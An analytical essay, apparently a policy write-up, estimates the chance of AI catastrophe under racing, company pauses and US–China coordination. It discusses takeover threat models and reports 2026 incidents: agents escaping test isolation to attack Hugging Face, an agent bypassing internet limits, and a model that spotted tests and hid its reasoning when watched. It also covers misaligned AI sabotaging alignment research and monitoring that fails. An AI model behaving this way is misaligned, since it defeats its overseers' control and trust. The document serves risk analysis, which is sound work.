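Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest claim about this trajectory in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare training with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People evolved desires that usually led to children, but once they were clever enough, they invented contraception and could satisfy those desires without having children. Similarly, an AI might acquire drives that produce good behavior during training but very different behavior once it has more options.

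The best reply is that developers, unlike evolution, can train a system in situations chosen to expose bad motives, inspect its internal workings, and try again. Evolution also never selected people for caring about their genes as such. These differences weaken the analogy a good deal, but they don't show that the developers' methods would work on a system able to recognize a test. A company that adds no safety effort also may not use those methods thoroughly.

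Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with almost any goal would do better without humans, because humans use resources and might interfere. Critics answer that this applies mainly to goals without a natural limit, and that an AI's goals might be as modest as most human ambitions, which don't require conquering the world. But companies have strong reasons to build agents that pursue long tasks persistently, and even modest goals can lead to conflict if people try to switch the system off.

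They also doubt that developers can learn from mistakes. A method that controls a weak system may fail on the first one strong enough to defeat humanity, and developers would then have no chance to try again. This is perhaps their strongest argument. A critic can reply that each generation of AI could help check a successor only slightly more capable than itself, but that requires progress in small steps, which a race with rapid self-improvement might not allow.

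Finally, the AI would have to be able to defeat humanity. John von Neumann, one of the most intelligent people who ever lived, couldn't have taken over the world from a computer terminal. But an AI could run as millions of fast copies. New weapons might be impossible, or might require large experiments that people would notice. But Alexander points out that the AI might not need a weapon if it controlled so much of the economy and government that people could no longer coordinate against it.

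Each of these replies leaves some chance that humanity survives, though none proves that superhuman AI would be safe. If five necessary steps each had a 95% chance, given the steps before them, the chance of all five would be 77%. That is close to the AI Futures Project's 75% for full-speed development and Greenblatt's 75% for a world with almost no safety effort. To be nearly certain of catastrophe, a forecaster must be almost sure of every step or have a reason to think that if one happens, the others will too.

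### The case for low risk

One critic of the book puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at only 2.6%, using a chain of five steps.

| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build superintelligent AI agents | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned | 30% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods also fail | 30% | 8.1% |
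| No near miss leads people to shut the systems down | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 2.6% |

The second step relies partly on the reasoning that models write out, which developers can read. The critic argues that if training normally produced catastrophic misalignment, developers should already see models considering takeover in that text, since models are not yet clever enough to hide it. The absence of such reasoning is reassuring, but a system with no chance of taking over has little reason to plan for it. The evidence will be more informative when models are more capable, provided their reasoning stays readable.

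The third step assumes that AI can help with alignment research, but a misaligned AI might deliberately do this work badly. Alexander replies that such an AI would want its successor to share its own goals rather than random ones. It would therefore have to do good alignment research in secret while giving its developers false results, which is harder to hide than plain failure. However, someone would still have to check for this deception, and a company in a hurry might not.

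For the fourth step, the critic points to the Chernobyl disaster, after which some countries turned against nuclear power. Yudkowsky and Soares counter that Covid did not lead to stricter safety rules for laboratories. They also expect any warning to come from a much weaker system, so companies could blame misuse or a bug and continue.

The 2.6% includes a 70% chance that better alignment methods succeed where ordinary training fails, and a 60% chance that people shut the systems down after a near miss, so it is not an estimate for this trajectory. Without the shutdown, the same figures give 6.5%. If nobody developed better methods either, the risk would be 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 22%. If people continued today's safety research but did not respond to warnings, the risk would be between 6.5% and 22%. The critic also estimates about an 8% chance that people cause an existential catastrophe with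 AI, which the 2.6% leaves out.

Much of the apparent gap between this optimist and the pessimists therefore comes from the human response. The largest remaining disagreement is over how likely ordinary training is to produce misaligned AI. If misalignment were certain and the critic's other two figures were right, the estimate would rise from 22% to 72%, close to the prominent estimates of 75%.

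A more general argument for low risk is that many people have predicted human extinction before, and all of them were wrong. This is a good reason not to trust a prediction of extinction just because it sounds plausible. But it is weak evidence about the size of a new danger, because no one would be left to record a correct prediction.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken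 into three real organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

These incidents show that leading developers could not reliably keep their agents within the limits they had set. Hundreds of agents also worked together on an attack, which weakens the optimistic argument that current AI failures are, as Alexander describes them, bizarre and uncoordinated.

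METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored, and the incidents don't show that they wanted power or wished anyone harm. The evidence fits both a pessimistic and an optimistic reading. A pessimist can say that the agents pursued something related to their task in a way nobody intended, just as Yudkowsky and Soares predict. An optimist can say that developers had set the agents a hacking task and then failed to contain them, which is a security problem with ordinary solutions.

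Suppose, with invented figures, that someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and expects incidents like these 90% of the time if it is hard and 60% of the time if it is easy. Seeing them should raise that person's estimate that alignment is hard from 50% to 60%, which is a real change but not enough to turn an optimist into a pessimist.

The evidence on detection is also mixed. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The failure came to light within days and people could stop it, as people who give low estimates of the risk would expect. But OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, four days after the disclosure. A more capable system might leave fewer traces, and failures that went unnoticed can't be counted.

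The public response to the July attack gives a little evidence that a small warning shot leads to limited measures. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, and the White House accord followed in September, but no government has halted development. The attack was far smaller than the scares Alexander has in mind, so the response doesn't refute the critic's 60% chance of a shutdown.

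Developers rate the risk from current models much lower. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 as very low but not negligible. International Business Times reports that Hubinger considers the extinction risk from present chatbots low, and cites a finding by Bengio and colleagues that deployed systems cannot take control of humanity. Yet Hubinger puts the risk over the next decade at more than 10%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%.

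These statements are consistent because they are about different systems. Today's models are safe partly because they lack the ability to take over, and that protection disappears as models become more capable. A low risk rating would be more informative about future systems if it rested on good evidence about a model's goals, since good goals might carry over to its successors. Hubinger says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one.

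## Risk if the leading labs slow down

The AI Futures Project's figure of about 40% comes closest to an estimate for this trajectory, but it applies to a slowdown that the US government enforces. A company that slows down by choice usually has less time.

### Spending a lead on safety

Suppose the leading company has an AI system on 1 January that can do much of the work of safety research, and its nearest rival has one six months later, on 1 July. After reaching that stage, each company needs another six months at full speed to build a dangerous system, meaning one that could take over the world if misaligned. Without extra safety work, a dangerous system carries a 60% chance of catastrophe. Each month the leader spends on safety instead of capabilities removes a tenth of the remaining risk. All these numbers are invented.

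| Length of pause | Leader's dangerous system arrives | Lead left | Risk from that system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 July | 6 months | 60% |
| 2 months | 1 September | 4 months | 49% |
| 4 months | 1 November | 2 months | 39% |
| 6 months | 1 January | None | 32% |
| 8 months | 1 March | Rival is 2 months ahead | 26% |

Lengthening the pause keeps reducing the risk from the leader's own system, but not the risk to the world. After a four-month pause, a leader whose system turned out to be safe would have two months to protect the world from the rival's system, perhaps by sharing its safety methods or helping the government to step in. After a six-month pause, both systems arrive at the same time, with a 32% risk from the leader's and a 60% risk from the rival's. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one system causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.68 × 0.4, or 73%, which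 is worse than not pausing. The leader should therefore use most of its lead, but not all of it.

Publishing the safety work would lower the risk. If the rival used everything the leader had learned in six months, each system would carry a 32% risk, and the combined risk would be 54%. But a rival in a hurry might ignore methods that slowed it down.

A lead can also last longer than its nominal length, because rivals that copy the leader slow down when it does. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up, but that year is available only if all the American companies stop. A company acting alone has only its lead over the next American company, which is 2–9 months in Greenblatt's Plan C.

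### Where the 75% and the 40% come from

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to slow down frontier development:

- **A temporary stop.** Companies may not improve their most capable models at all.
- **Shares of computing power.** Companies must use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable.
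- **A waiting period.** Companies may use a model for AI research only when about nine months have passed since they finished training it.
- **A cap on risk.** Companies must keep their estimated risk of causing an existential catastrophe below a legal limit.

The 40% figure applies to the cap on risk. Under this proposal, outside assessors would have the same access to a company as its employees. They would examine its safety case and estimate the chance that its work over a coming period would cause a catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates, and a company above the limit would have to reduce its risk. It could do so by slowing down, withdrawing a model that had misbehaved, or choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people could read. A company with good evidence of safety could move faster.

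In a worked example, takeoff at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. With the example's cap, the risk falls to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this averages about 1% risk per company per month.

With a cap of 1% per company per month, three companies over 18 months (54 company-months) face a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42%. The 75% risk at full speed corresponds to about 2.5% per company per month, so the cap removes roughly 60% of the monthly risk. The total of about 40% assumes that the regulated takeoff also lasts around 18 months. If the rules stretched it to 30 months, the same cap would allow a total risk of 60%, and the cap would have to be about 0.6% to keep the total at 40%.

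Even 1% a month is a very high risk for the law to allow. The AI Futures Project points out that American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is nearly 14,000 times higher per hour, and the outcome would be far worse.

The authors give the 75% and 40% figures "for the sake of example" as the judgments of imaginary assessors, and did not calculate them. They call themselves highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard alignment is. Their mathematical model estimates how much each policy would delay new capabilities, but not how much the delay would reduce the risk. The 40% reflects their belief that about a year of extra time, used well, would reduce the risk substantially. They suggest setting the limit at whatever risk the United States could achieve on its own without being overtaken, which would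 be higher than 40% if its lead over China were shorter.

The estimate also depends on competent and independent assessors. The authors expect companies to pressure them, and warn that a hostile government could use the assessors' subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. Even honest assessors would have trouble telling whether a system is safe. The forum post *ai companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* notes that there could be an 80% chance that an AI system is not scheming against its developers, yet no good way to find out. Lowering an estimated risk from about 3% to 0.25% takes evidence that is 13 times as likely to appear if the system is safe as if it is dangerous.

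The 40% applies to a policy that the group proposed but no longer puts first. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, and cites a post in which the group argues that safety cases are currently the wrong basis for a slowdown.

The 40% also depends on all three companies keeping to the cap. If only one kept its risk to 1% a month and the others continued at full speed, the same arithmetic would give a total risk of 67%. This ignores how the rivals might react, which Gan's model of the race includes. The AI Futures Project thinks companies might agree on a common risk limit without a government, but calls such an agreement very fragile.

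### What success requires in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, has two endings that illustrate how much else has to go right for a slowdown to prevent catastrophe. In both, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, finds signs that its newest AI system is misaligned while a Chinese rival is close behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using the system. The committee keeps using it in the race ending, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts the system and people stay in control.

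The slowdown works because the evidence of misalignment appears before the system is too powerful to stop, and because the committee takes it seriously. Outside researchers then catch the system deceiving its developers. The company shuts it down, goes back to an older model, and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. This solves enough of the alignment problem within months.

The good outcome in the scenario also depends on politics. The president uses the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to give OpenBrain the computing power of other American companies, which ends the domestic race and protects the lead. The United States later reaches a deal with China, and the few people who control the American superintelligence don't use it to make themselves permanent rulers. A company could do excellent safety research during a pause and still fail if any of these political conditions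 weren't met.

eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* describes this as the ending in which governments intervene, so it too is a poor model of purely voluntary restraint. The authors wrote the race ending first, as the course of events that seemed most plausible to them. They then looked for the likeliest way for people to keep control from the same starting point. They said that the result relied on optimistic assumptions about alignment and that they did not endorse many of the characters' decisions. The slowdown ending is therefore an argument that success is possible. It gives no reason to expect that most slowdowns would succeed.

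### The letter, the essays and the pauses of 2026

According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to prepare for an internationally coordinated slowdown of automated AI research. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for technical and political tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not commit anyone to slowing down. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan read the letter as implicitly claiming that companies are close to completely automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter.

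Both companies also held back some of their own work in the following months.

| Announced or reported | Company | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models | Just over two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks |
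| September | OpenAI | Most other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model for AI research | 14 days |

The Indian Express's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports the first of OpenAI's pauses, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the date when its largest run restarted. Anthropic described its summer measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI paused training in September after an agent in training bypassed internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters'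 *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably keep to what it was authorized to do.

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive argued for a longer delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to advance alignment. He said his views had changed because AI had begun to speed up AI development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm might do. He proposed that companies let in outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments try to reach a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to letting in evaluators.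 Amodei expected some kinds of coordination between companies to need government support because of legal obstacles.

His second essay followed on 30 November. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's initial training from November to January, and would extend the delay if not satisfied with its progress on safety. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. Staff used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems.

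### Why these pauses differ from the slowdown in the estimates

The pauses delay AI progress by less than their combined length. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay at Anthropic would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so when training starts they can build a better model than they could have in November.

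The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff. Lifland thinks it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. That is less than a tenth of the shorter delay Amodei asked for in September. Amodei recommends that the law require 60–90 days, which by the same model would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

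The statistician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Even this is generous, because it treats each wait as a complete stop, when Anthropic could keep using its older models for research.

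What developers do during a pause matters as well as how long it lasts. The estimates assume that they use the time to make the next system safer. Much of the work in 2026 went into security, monitoring and containment, which are useful but don't show whether a model has good goals. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that Astra detected around half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under a cap on risk, assessors would have had to count that uncertainty against the company.

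Outside scrutiny has also fallen short of the level assumed in the 40% figure. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but says the companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that written risk assessments would restrain a company that wanted to get around them.

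The most important difference is that no government enforced a common limit. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that President Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead over China, and that Beijing dismissed calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". The companies paused at different times and for different reasons, and each decided for itself when to resume.

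These pauses still have some value because they show that a leading company will interrupt an expensive training run when it is worried enough, which many people might have doubted a year earlier. Lifland welcomes the 14-day wait partly as practice for longer ones. But the world of late 2026 remains much closer to the trajectory with no added safety effort than to the one assumed in the 40% estimate.

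Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what a longer slowdown could achieve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he mentions international coordination only briefly. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead allows. He doesn't believe that developers are a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping them. Amodei's earlier claim, that a year or two could *greatly reduce* the risk, is easier to defend, because a fall from 75% to 40% would be a great reduction even though the remaining risk would be very high.

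### Objections to a partial slowdown

**A pause may let a less careful company take the lead.** Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if all slow down but a company that pauses alone falls behind. It could lose customers, investors and researchers within weeks. Since 2025, OpenAI has stated in its safety rules that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, as 80,000 Hours reports. The least careful company could then set the standard for the others.

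A leader can reduce this danger by resuming work before anyone overtakes it. The AI Futures Project recommends that the United States do this if China comes close. The leader would need good information about its rivals, and if it misjudged its lead by a few months, it could lose it. But racing ahead doesn't reliably protect a lead either, because American companies cannot yet keep out hackers working for a foreign state. If China can steal each new model, a faster American company also speeds up China. Slowing down while improving security might leave the United States further ahead than racing would by the time AI surpasses human abilities.

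The comparison with a prisoner's dilemma may also be too pessimistic. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do. But a chief executive who believes that a race could kill everyone would rather slow down if the others did too. The main obstacle is then trust, and commitments that outsiders can check would help. The evaluators in Amodei's plan are meant to do this checking, so the limits on their access are a serious weakness. The prisoner's dilemma still fits executives who think the danger is small.

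Another reason to be wary of the objection is that almost any company can see itself as the careful one and conclude that it must stay ahead for everyone's sake. If all the companies reason this way, none of them will slow down.

**Computing power added during a pause may make later progress faster.** Companies could keep buying chips and building data centers while training is paused. If the computing power available for training doubled every six months, a company that resumed after a year could immediately train with four times as much as before. Capabilities might then jump, which would shorten the most dangerous period and leave little time to study the intermediate systems.

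The danger from stored-up computing power depends on how the pause is designed. Companies required to use most of their computing power for customers and safety research wouldn't need to leave chips idle, though they would still own those chips when the rules ended. A government could also raise the limits gradually. The AI Futures Project worries less about this problem in a domestic slowdown than in an international one, which could last much longer and let far more computing power accumulate. It expects some progress to continue in either case. During a pause in training, companies could generate data for later use, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

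**Safety research needs the stronger models.** Researchers learn a great deal by testing ideas on real systems, and methods that work on weak models may fail on strong ones. Amodei thinks a pause would have been pointless in 2023, because studying the risks of agents on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight, so he thinks researchers would have plenty to do with the extra time from a slowdown.

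The objection is stronger for people who doubt that research during a pause would be productive. In one online debate, a participant who put the chance of human extinction from AI within 30 years at about 4% argued that a one-year pause would barely change it. He thought safety research depends on constant feedback from new technology and its use in the real world, and that a pause would interrupt both.

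His opponent, a safety researcher, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 30%, and thought that a well-timed two-year pause would cut it by a half or a third. He would stop only the growth of general capabilities, so people could keep using AI and learning from it. He also argued that a fast takeoff would disrupt the feedback, because each system would become obsolete before anyone understood it. In his example, a pause might give developers two years with 70% of their effort on alignment, instead of a few months after the automation of AI research with perhaps 7%. That would be roughly a hundred times as much alignment work, but he expected it to remove no more than about half of the risk. Two years is also longer than any lead a company is likely to have, so a slowdown within one company's lead should achieve less.

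**An early pause may prevent a later one.** Politicians and investors may tolerate only one pause. In the example of the company with a six-month lead, suppose safety research is half as productive before AI can do much of the work. Each month would then remove a twentieth of the remaining risk, and a four-month pause would lower it from 60% to 49%. The same pause a little later, once AI can do that work, would lower it from 60% to 39%.

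The case for waiting to slow down until AI greatly speeds up AI research is that systems at that stage could do more of the safety work and would be closer to the systems that developers need to understand. But they would also be better able to sabotage the research or pass their own goals to their successors. A rule against using the newest models for AI research would delay that danger.

In August, the AI Futures Project was confident that aggressive slowing should begin roughly when AI fully automates coding, which its members expected at median dates between 2027 and 2030. Some members thought starting immediately was clearly good, while others thought it would make little difference. Slowing down early adds time mostly before coding is automated, and only partly during takeoff.

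Waiting is also risky, because the later pause may never happen. A government could change its mind, or people could argue about whether AI had reached the milestone until it had passed more dangerous ones. Signs of the acceleration that would justify a slowdown have already appeared. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Reuters. The AI Futures Project also thinks that starting small would build experience and make later restrictions easier to introduce. It suggested beginning with a requirement to spend 5–20% of computing power on safety research.

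By December, Lifland wanted a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly because he thought an American pause would show China that the United States was serious and buy time to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he thought the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing the race.

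## Risk under global coordination

The main published estimate for a world in which the United States and China agree to slow down is Kokotajlo's, at roughly 15% for a total catastrophe. It assumes that the two countries carry out *AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario his group published in July 2026. He told 80,000 Hours that those odds were like playing Russian roulette with everyone, and that different people would give different figures. He still recommends the plan as the least bad one he knows. The 5–20% chance that governments do Plan A, or something like it, is based on quick guesses by each author.

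### The agreement in *AI 2040*

The scenario combines advice with prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that in the scenario the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries pursue their own interests and cheat if that benefits them. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, contributed some of the scenario's text.

In the story, AI is the main issue of the 2028 presidential election. The new president then proposes joint rules to China when superintelligence is about a year away.

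| Period | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two countries make the deal and stop AI development for about six months while they set up inspections |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, by the same amount at the same time |
| Mid-2030s | Development stops at AI that matches the top human experts |
| 2040 | Once researchers have solved alignment, governments give AI final control over the most dangerous weapons, and superintelligence follows |

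Under the agreement, companies may keep improving their models, but they may not let AI systems take over AI research and rapidly build their own successors. Progress continues at roughly the pace of the past two decades. Companies must publish what they do in data centers that train frontier models, including their training methods and alignment techniques. Data centers that serve customers stay private, and companies don't release the finished models for download, so terrorists can't strip out the safeguards.

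Kokotajlo considers the ban on rapid self-improvement the most important part of the deal, and open research the next most important. Open research lets scientists notice dangerous methods sooner. It also lets companies in other countries catch up, which he wants because he fears a world where one company or government has far better AI than everyone else. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. He replies that a company could disguise dangerous research as alignment work, and that with monthly inspections it would have a month to race before the next one.

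Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal, in which both countries can take their time over safety without worrying that the other will cut corners. The deal leaves each government to regulate its own companies, without a global regulator. Each government watches what the others allow, and bargains or makes threats when something frightens it.

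### Checking compliance

The two governments in the scenario don't trust each other, so each has to confirm that the other's declared data centers are being used as their owners claim, and that the other has no undeclared ones.

Both tasks depend on controlling AI chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design them, and only a few factories make them, so inspectors at the factories could track every new chip to its destination. Most existing chips are in enormous data centers that are hard to hide, and investigators could use sales records to find many of the others. Astral Codex Ten reports the scenario's estimate that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. The two countries would then move these chips to licensed sites that both could inspect.

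Alexander expects engineers to need another one or two years to finish the monitoring devices for these sites. Kokotajlo estimates that the first hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data center. Governments could start before the devices are ready by sending inspectors to check that the chips are cold and switched off. But customers would also lose their AI services, and a crash program to get monitored sites working would take 6–18 months.

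Chip smuggling could prevent a deal even if both governments wanted one. Smugglers have brought chips into China despite American export controls, and the Chinese government may not know where they all are. If it doesn't, it couldn't prove that none of them were in a secret project. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing the export controls properly or repealing them.

### How the plan could fail

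Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve an AI system that looks safe but isn't. This could happen at any time, but he worries most about the early years, before regulators and scientists have learned much from the open research.

The alignment work begins with systems that nobody trusts. AIs from rival companies watch everything each system does, and other teams keep trying to defeat the monitoring. Connections out of the data centers are so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades. Under these controls, researchers can look for what in training made a system dishonest, change it, and train again. Kokotajlo hopes a few years of this would produce expert-level AI that is honest in every situation researchers can test. Vast numbers of these AIs would then search for methods that also work in untested situations and on more powerful successors.

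He doubts that ten years would be enough for human researchers alone, but finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion honest AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people. His optimism therefore depends on getting expert-level AI that is really trying to help. Governments can extend the pause if researchers know they have failed at this, but researchers who wrongly believe they have succeeded will leave the hardest part of the research to systems that may sabotage it.

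Kokotajlo's second-greatest worry is that the agreement will collapse. A war over Taiwan could end the inspections, or a new president could decide to race. Computing power built up during the deal would then speed up the race. He suggests that if superintelligence was a year away in 2029, it might be only a month away in 2033.

The paper therefore proposes that the United States and China make all their new data centers easy for the other side to destroy. Each country's chips could need a regular code from the other to keep working. They could also build their new data centers abroad, with American ones in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. Seizing a site there would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at one near Washington.

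The authors consider hidden projects a smaller danger because they would have so few chips. Alexander reports an estimate that China would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with the 1.5% of its chips that inspectors had missed. Kokotajlo adds that if so few chips could produce superintelligence in two years, today's companies could do it in months with all of theirs. Anyone who fears a hidden project should therefore fear the present race more. This is a good argument for preferring the agreement to a race, but it doesn't make a hidden project any less dangerous.

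Researchers might also discover a much more efficient way to train AI, and open research would spread the discovery to everyone. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would restrict the publication of such advances and penalize violations. Another points out that if the two governments shared the secret, each could run a superintelligence without the other knowing. Kokotajlo is open to stricter rules but thinks limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

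Finally, the people in charge could abuse their power. A president could have developers train AI systems to be secretly loyal to him. Published training records would make this much harder, and competing companies in several countries would limit what any one leader could do. Kokotajlo admits that these protections aren't enough.

His group has tested some of these possibilities in about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A, and these went much better on average than the others. In roughly two games that went badly, the players restricted computing power without opening up the research. Alignment made little progress, a new American administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another game, alignment succeeded, but the American president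 made himself a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

The games help identify ways the plan could go wrong, but they can't support a figure of 15%. Ten games are too few, and whoever plays the AI systems decides whether they are aligned, which is what a forecaster would want to know.

### Whether 15% is consistent with the chance of collapse

Greenblatt puts the risk under his own Plan A at only 7%, close to the 6% that Gan's economic model gives for a common rule on speed. Kokotajlo's estimate is 15%, and part of the difference probably comes from definitions. Greenblatt assumes that cooperation lasts and counts only AI takeover, while Kokotajlo gave his figure during a discussion of concentrated power and seems to include other kinds of catastrophe.

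Friedman reports a 48% chance that the agreement in *AI 2040* collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is 7% in the other 52% of cases, the risk after a collapse or impairment would have to average 24% for the total to be 15%. If that average were 75%, as in the AI Futures Project's example of a full-speed race, the total would be 40%.

The 15% estimate therefore makes sense only if a failed agreement usually leaves the world much safer than a race would have. That is possible, since an impaired agreement might still slow development, and even a collapsed one would leave behind years of alignment research. But Kokotajlo claims only that a collapse would be no worse than having no deal, and maybe somewhat better. If he is right, 15% looks too low. The comparison is too rough to give a corrected estimate, but it shows that the risk depends heavily on what happens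 after an agreement breaks down.

### Why MIRI researchers prefer a halt

In November 2025, researchers at MIRI proposed an international agreement that would halt work towards superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips, and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI. *AI 2040* includes a similar option, Plan S ("shut it all down"), which Kokotajlo considers far more reasonable than a race.

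The two groups agree that a race is dangerous but disagree about whether a managed slowdown can produce expert-level AI that is trustworthy enough to help. According to Kokotajlo, MIRI thinks the people in charge would mistakenly approve systems that only seemed aligned before reaching that point. If so, the plan would fail even at a slower pace, because all the later research depends on those systems.

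An example with invented numbers shows why this assumption matters. Suppose governments raise the ceiling on capabilities five times, each time with a 2% chance of approving a system that causes a catastrophe. The total risk is then about 10%. If tests are bad at revealing a system's real motives and the chance is 15% each time, the total is about 56%. A halt avoids these decisions for as long as it lasts.

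A halt might have to last a very long time, though. One commenter on the announcement thinks people may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, and would use a halt to raise human intelligence first. Kokotajlo thinks raising the intelligence of the whole population would be almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60.

He prefers the slowdown mainly because he expects any agreement to break down eventually. Alexander cites as precedents the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. If an agreement has a 48% chance of serious trouble in its first ten years and the risk stays constant, it has a 14% chance of avoiding it for 30 years. A halt might be simpler to enforce than Plan A and therefore last longer. But if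 it collapsed after ten years, researchers would have had no expert-level AI to help with alignment during that time.

A halt also gives a hidden project time to catch up with the open ones. Under Plan A, governments can let the open projects move just fast enough to stay ahead. But a halt would spare people most of the social upheaval in *AI 2040*, where only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2037. Kokotajlo says he would probably favor something closer to Plan S if he became convinced that agreements could remain stable for decades.

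### When keeping an agreement pays

A 2025 paper on hardware-enabled guarantees (chip features that prove or enforce how people use the chips) analyzes cooperation as a game between rivals. Under its assumed payoffs, if the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%, cooperation is stable as long as a defector's chance of winning the race is below 0.74.

A simple example with invented payoffs shows where such a threshold can come from. Say that a country values winning the race at 3 points, continued cooperation at 2, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If it defects, there is a probability *r* of catastrophe. If no catastrophe happens, it wins with probability *w*. Defection is then worth 3 × (1 − r) × w on average, and cooperation is better as long as this is less than 2:

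w < 2 / (3 × (1 − r))

| Risk of catastrophe after defection | Cooperation is better if the chance of winning is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 30% | 95% |
| Above 33% | Cooperation is always better |

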